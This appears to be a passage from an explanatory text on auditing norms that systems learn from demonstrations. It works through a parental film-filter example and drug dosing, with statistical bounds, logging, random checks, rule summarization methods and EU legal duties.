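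The auditor can begin by testing the learned constraint on demonstrations that the learning algorithm never received. Suppose the parents have approved 100 films and the designers set 20 of them aside. If the constraint forbids any of the 20, it is too strict, unless the parents approved that film as an exception. If it permits all 20, it could still forbid up to 14% of the films they would approve, since a constraint that forbids 14% would pass this test about one time in twenty.

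Held-out demonstrations contain only acceptable choices, so a constraint that forbids nothing fits them perfectly. A policy that reproduces the demonstrations is also weak evidence that the inferred norm is correct, because different constraints can fit them equally well and a norm that rarely changes a choice hardly affects the match. Demonstrations also cover situations the demonstrator has already handled. If a film recommender learns from parents' demonstrations, their daughter's ratings may lead it to quite different films.

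The auditor should therefore also try films the parents have refused, again using ones the algorithm has not seen. If the catalogue contains 50 forbidden films and the filter misses one, a test of 30 forbidden films picked at random has a 60% chance of including it. But the refused films that parents remember are probably the obvious ones, which any sensible filter blocks. To find harder cases, the auditor can switch the filter off, list the films the recommender would then rank highest for the daughter, and ask the parents about each.

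To find out which feature the constraint depends on, the auditor compares cases that differ in one respect.

| What changes | What stays the same | Mistake the pair can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Friday becomes Tuesday | A horror film, with the cousin present | A rule about days instead of company |
| 90 minutes becomes 150 | A comedy on a Saturday | A ban on long films |
| Animation becomes live action | A gentle family story | A ban on everything except animation |
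| A gentle drama becomes a harrowing one | Genre and length | A missing feature |

The two films in the last row have the same description, so the constraint must classify them the same way. If the parents' answers about them differ, no constraint based on those descriptions can be right about both films, and the designers need to describe films better.

An auditor can't learn what people prefer about a feature from pairs in which it never varies. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) calls the features that do vary a dataset's "measurable preferences". The paper compares two collections of people's choices between chatbot answers. Participants received the same instructions in both, but the answers in one came from 21 language models, while those in the other came from a single model asked for four answers with diverse values. Answers from the 21 models differed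 mostly in style, tone and whether the model refused to answer, while the single model's answers differed mostly in content. An auditor can check which features vary within the pairs before asking the parents anything.

### Estimating violations from old logs

The auditor also needs to know how often the new policy would break the norm in ordinary use. This is fairly simple for films. The auditor gives the recommender the contexts of past evenings, records which films it would propose, and asks the parents about them, without anyone having to watch them.

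For drug doses, doctors often learn whether a dose harms a patient only after giving it. The auditor can then reweight the records of an older policy to estimate the violation rate $v$ of the new one:

$$\hat v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i \mid c_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i \mid c_i)}\; e_i$$

Here $e_i$ is 1 if the recorded choice $a_i$ in context $c_i$ broke the norm, and 0 otherwise. If the old policy gave a certain dose to a certain kind of patient 10% of the time and the new policy would give it 2% of the time, each such record has a weight of 0.2. If the new policy would give it 50% of the time, the weight is 5.

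The estimate could be too low by chance, so the auditor adds a margin. If no weight exceeds $w_{\max}$, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$v \;\le\; \hat v + w_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 independent records, weights of up to 5 and 95% confidence, the margin is 6.1 percentage points, so a log with no violations would support only the claim that the violation rate is below 6.1%. Other bounds can be tighter, but sequences of actions are hard for all of them because the weights multiply. If each of ten steps has a weight of 1.5, the whole sequence has a weight of 58, and the margin above grows to about 70 points. If the old policy never gave a particular dose, there are no records of that dose to reweight.

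Thomas et al. (2019), in *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines*, made confidence bounds a condition for releasing a solution. In their "Seldonian" approach, the user defines the undesirable behavior, and the algorithm must avoid it with a chosen probability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same procedure to language models. The algorithm splits its data in two and uses one part to choose a candidate and the other to calculate an upper bound on the candidate's unsafe behavior. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". The bound needs separate data because a candidate chosen for looking safe on some records will probably look safer on those records than it is.

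This works well when the user can write the definition down. In an example described by UMass, the researchers used data from 43,303 students and compared how far standard algorithms overpredicted men's and women's grades. A limit on that difference can be written as a short formula, but the parents cannot write a formula for which films would give their daughter nightmares. If the designers used the learned constraint as the definition, the test would show only that the policy obeys it. The values of $e_i$ have to come from people's judgments or recorded harm.

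The bound also assumes that future contexts resemble those in the log. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a 2022 extension of the Seldonian approach that keeps the guarantee valid when the mix of people changes. Practical experience was limited when the framework appeared, and Stanford News (2019) reported that the group was not yet ready to test its diabetes dosing algorithm on real patients.

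### Records and random checks during use

Once the system is in use, it should store enough about each choice for somebody to reconstruct it.

| Record | Use in an audit |
|---|---|
| Context | Finding situations in which errors cluster |
| All options, including blocked ones | Checking what the filter prevented |
| Probability of each option | Calculating weights for later estimates |
| Learned acceptability score | Telling a borderline case from a confident mistake |
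| Policy that acted | Locating the component that failed |
| Version of the constraint | Finding other choices with the same error |

Thompson sampling does not directly calculate the probability of choosing each option, but designers can estimate it by repeating the random draw, say 1,000 times, before the system updates. For Behavior Constrained Thompson Sampling, they should also store the draw that decided the choice. If the system chose a forbidden film with an average acceptability of 0.2 because the draw was 0.8, the violation was partly due to chance. An average of 0.8 would mean that the system had learned the norm wrongly.

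In the policy orchestration of Noothigattu and colleagues, the record of which policy acted can similarly narrow down the cause of a violation. If Pac-Man eats a ghost while the norm-following policy is acting, the likely causes are the inferred reward and the policy trained on it. If the reward-seeking policy is acting, the auditor should check the orchestrator and the weight it gives the norm.

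People then judge a random sample of the system's choices. If $n$ independent checks find no violation, the highest violation rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Finding no violations in 300 checks supports a violation rate below about 1%. Supporting a rate below 0.1% requires about 3,000 checks with no violations. A single violation in 300 checks raises the upper limit on the rate from 1% to 1.6%.

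At one choice per evening, a single family would take ten months to reach 300 choices and more than eight years to reach 3,000. An auditor could combine the records of many families, but the resulting average might hide a family whose filter fails often. It is better to have the recommender propose films for imagined evenings, with varied catalogues and company, and ask the parents to judge the proposals. The result applies to real evenings only to the extent that the imagined ones resemble them.

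Random checks also work badly for rare situations. Suppose the cousin's visits account for one decision in 200. A sample of 300 decisions contains 1.5 such visits on average. Even if the recommender broke the norm on every visit, the audit would find nothing 22% of the time. Seeing 300 visits would take about 60,000 random checks, so the auditor should search the log for visits and sample them separately. The overall violation rate is then

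$$p = \frac{199}{200}\, p_{\text{ordinary}} + \frac{1}{200}\, p_{\text{visit}}$$

If the log contains fewer than 300 visits, imagined evenings can supply the rest.

The parents should also judge blocked films, which they can do without anyone watching them. If they would have allowed 20 out of 100 blocked films drawn at random, between about 13% and 29% of the filter's blocks are mistakes. Many of those films may not interest the daughter. To measure what she loses, the auditor can sample evenings, find the film the recommender would have chosen each evening without the filter, and ask the parents about it if the filter blocked it. Doctors can review blocked doses in the same way, although their opinion of a dose is weaker evidence than its effect on a patient.

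The auditor should show the parents allowed and blocked films in mixed order, without the filter's verdict, and ask whether they would permit each one. The auditor should ask for this verdict directly because Balagopalan and colleagues found that people's factual descriptions imply more violations than their direct verdicts. The parents will also make mistakes. If they wrongly object to 1% of acceptable films, 300 checks will produce about three false alarms, so the auditor should ask again about every objection and some of the approvals.

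### Making the constraint readable

Checking single films can show that a constraint is wrong without showing what rule it follows. In a small grid, a designer can see the forbidden region by coloring each cell by its learned cost. Liu and colleagues included grids in their benchmark for this purpose. Their highway tasks are much harder to draw because the car receives 76 measurements. A designer could map two measurements at a time, but there are 2,850 pairs, and each map depends on the values chosen for the other 74 measurements.

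Another option is to train a small decision tree, a series of simple questions, to imitate the constraint's decisions, and then check how often the two agree on new cases. This works well for a norm that depends on one or two features, but much less well for one that weighs many mild concerns. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) proves that a tree exactly reproducing a majority vote among $d$ considerations needs at least $2^{(d-1)/2}$ endpoints, which is 32,768 for 31 considerations. A tree small enough for the parents to read would suggest that only a few of their concerns mattered.

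Language models can instead summarize people's choices as written principles. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) starts from pairs of chatbot answers in which somebody marked the better one. A language model proposes principles that might explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". A program groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each remaining principle to the recorded choices, and the program keeps the principles that best predict those choices in a short list called a constitution. To test the constitution, the method has a language model use it to predict choices that were not used to write it.

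Language models already reflect many common preferences, so they can predict people's choices without any constitution, which weakens the test. On ordinary choices the constitution made almost no difference, so Findeis and colleagues also reversed every choice, making the worse answer the preferred one. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed choices without a constitution and 66% with one that the program had derived from 65 comparisons. In a larger run with 324 comparisons, the figures were 34% and 61%. If the parents' norm resembles common ideas about children's films, a language model may predict their answers well even from a poor summary, so an auditor should compare the model's predictions with and without the summary.

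Another problem, according to Clifford and colleagues, is that a list of principles does not settle what to do when two of them conflict, so whoever applies the list has to decide. They compared several ways of applying the same principles to new choices, using three datasets and six language models. They also tested a refined method, ICAI+, which drops weak principles early and rewrites borderline ones using examples where they succeed and fail. The table gives the average share of choices predicted correctly, where guessing would score 50%.

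| How the principles produce a prediction | Original method | ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the list | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| The principles take a majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| The most accurate relevant principle decides | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| A decision tree combines them | 58.0% | 62.3% |

The language model and the majority vote made the same prediction in 73% of cases with the original principles and 78% with the refined ones. Even a single principle is open to interpretation. When two different models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed about 73% of the time on which answer it favored, compared with 81% when the same model judged twice. The parents who approve a written summary have therefore approved a particular program's reading of it only if they have also seen that program's verdicts.

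Stronger models may raise these scores, but people's inconsistent choices limit how high any method can score. Movva and colleagues estimated how much accuracy is lost by predicting choices from readable features. Their program describes the difference between two answers with about four such features, such as "uses emojis". They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a method gives a higher score to a case in which the first answer won than to one in which it lost. The readable features averaged 0.672, against 0.766 for a neural network trained on the same choices. In 60% of 5,000 comparisons, at least one of the features matched the reason the person had written down, compared with 33% for features picked at random.

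*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) is the closest work to the film case. Its program describes films along ten dimensions proposed by a language model, including emotional depth and intensity of action. Participants made 20 choices between films. After each choice, some of them saw three of the program's conclusions about their taste and could correct them on a five-step scale from "skip" to "love". The corrections raised the accuracy of the program's predictions by 2.6 percentage points. Other participants could only confirm or remove each conclusion. Their feedback did not improve accuracy for films, but they clearly preferred summaries of their taste that used it to summaries that did not.

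People can evidently like one description of their preferences more than another even when it predicts their choices no better. Similarly, in *Beyond Preferences* (2026), survey participants strongly preferred principles based on people's stated reasons to those from Inverse Constitutional AI, but the choice of principles made little difference to the benchmark scores of models trained on them. The parents' approval of a summary should therefore not replace the tests on particular films. The tests matter even more if designers use the summary for training, as in *AutoRule* (2025), which extracts rules from a sample of 256 comparisons and turns them into rewards.

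These methods summarize people's choices. An auditor could also apply them to the filter, using pairs of films in which it permitted one and blocked the other, and compare the result with a summary of the parents' answers. No one appears to have published a test of this.

### After a failed audit

The designers should decide what counts as failure before they see any results, and prepare a safe fallback. For the family, the fallback could be a list of films the parents have approved one by one. If the constraint fails the audit, the recommender uses only that list until the designers have repaired the constraint.

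An audit can also fail because it has too little evidence. If 50 checks find no violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as 6%. The remedy is to collect more judgments, much as the method of Subramanian and colleagues calls for more demonstrations when it has too few.

When the audit finds violations, the repair depends on their cause. If the filter blocks live-action films because the parents' examples were all animated, it may be enough for the parents to approve some live-action films. If it permits harrowing dramas because genre is the only feature it uses, the designers have to add another feature. Blocking only the dramas that the audit found would leave all the other harrowing ones available.

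Sometimes the examples themselves are at fault. Movva and colleagues found that users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, tended to vote against refusals, often in favor of toxic content. When the researchers relabeled the harmful examples, a model trained on the relabeled data scored 37% better on safety and no worse overall. They could relabel the examples because they had a standard of harm that didn't depend on the votes. In the family's case, the designers have no such standard, so they should change a label only if the parents agree.

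The repaired constraint needs new test cases, since the designers have seen the old ones. Repeated testing also makes it more likely that an unsafe version will pass. If each unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing and the designers test ten of them, each on fresh data, at least one will pass about 40% of the time. The designers can compensate by using a stricter confidence level for each test. They also have to correct every copy of the constraint and keep choices made under the faulty version out of the next set of demonstrations.

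### Judges who disagree

Suppose the mother and father judge 300 films independently and disagree about 30. Any verdict the filter gives on those 30 will be wrong according to one parent. The auditor should report the filter's error rate on the 270 agreed films and list the disputed ones separately. The parents can then decide how to treat disputed films, for example by blocking any film that either of them refuses. They should choose this rule before they know which films it affects.

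Who has the authority to judge an inferred norm depends on the norm. Parents can set limits for their own daughter. She can report nightmares they did not know about, though she cannot overrule them. Judging a dose takes doctors who treat the kind of patient receiving it. Pedestrians and cyclists should help judge driving norms, along with drivers, because they bear some of the risk. Designers should not be the only judges of any norm, since they may share the assumptions that led to an error.

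Noothigattu and colleagues expected different people to demonstrate different versions of a norm and suggested dividing the records by person. Findeis and colleagues did this with two groups of people who had compared chatbot answers. Each group's constitution predicted its own choices better than the other group's did. One group seemed to prefer concise answers, and the other often wanted more detail. But the researchers had only 30 and 80 comparisons, so they tested each constitution on the same choices they had used to write it. An auditor who summarized each parent's norm separately should keep some of each parent's answers for testing.

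*Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues, 2026) collects competing reasons by having a language model simulate debates between invented characters. On average, the resulting principles predicted choices in creative tasks better than earlier methods did. Such a debate might suggest questions the parents had not considered, but it cannot replace their answers.

### Legal duties

No one appears to have published an audit of a deployed system that learned its norm from demonstrations. Existing law gives companies only indirect reasons to carry one out.

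The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for an independent audit every year and publish the report. The auditors check whether the company has met its duties under the act, which include assessing and reducing systemic risks, such as harm to minors, and considering how its recommender contributes to them. They could therefore examine a learned filter that affects what children see. But the act sets no maximum violation rate for a learned norm and does not require anyone to compare the filter's decisions with parents' judgments.

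The family's film service would probably not be subject to these audits, however large it became. The act defines an online platform as a service that spreads information at its users' request, but a subscription film service usually selects its own catalogue.

The EU's AI Act treats a program that proposes drug doses as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside certification. The rules for such devices, which do not apply yet, will require automatic logs. Makers will also have to show that the program performs accurately for its intended purpose and, if it keeps learning in use, limit the risk that biased outputs influence what it learns later. The act does not prescribe a test of whether the program has correctly inferred the doctors' unwritten limits.
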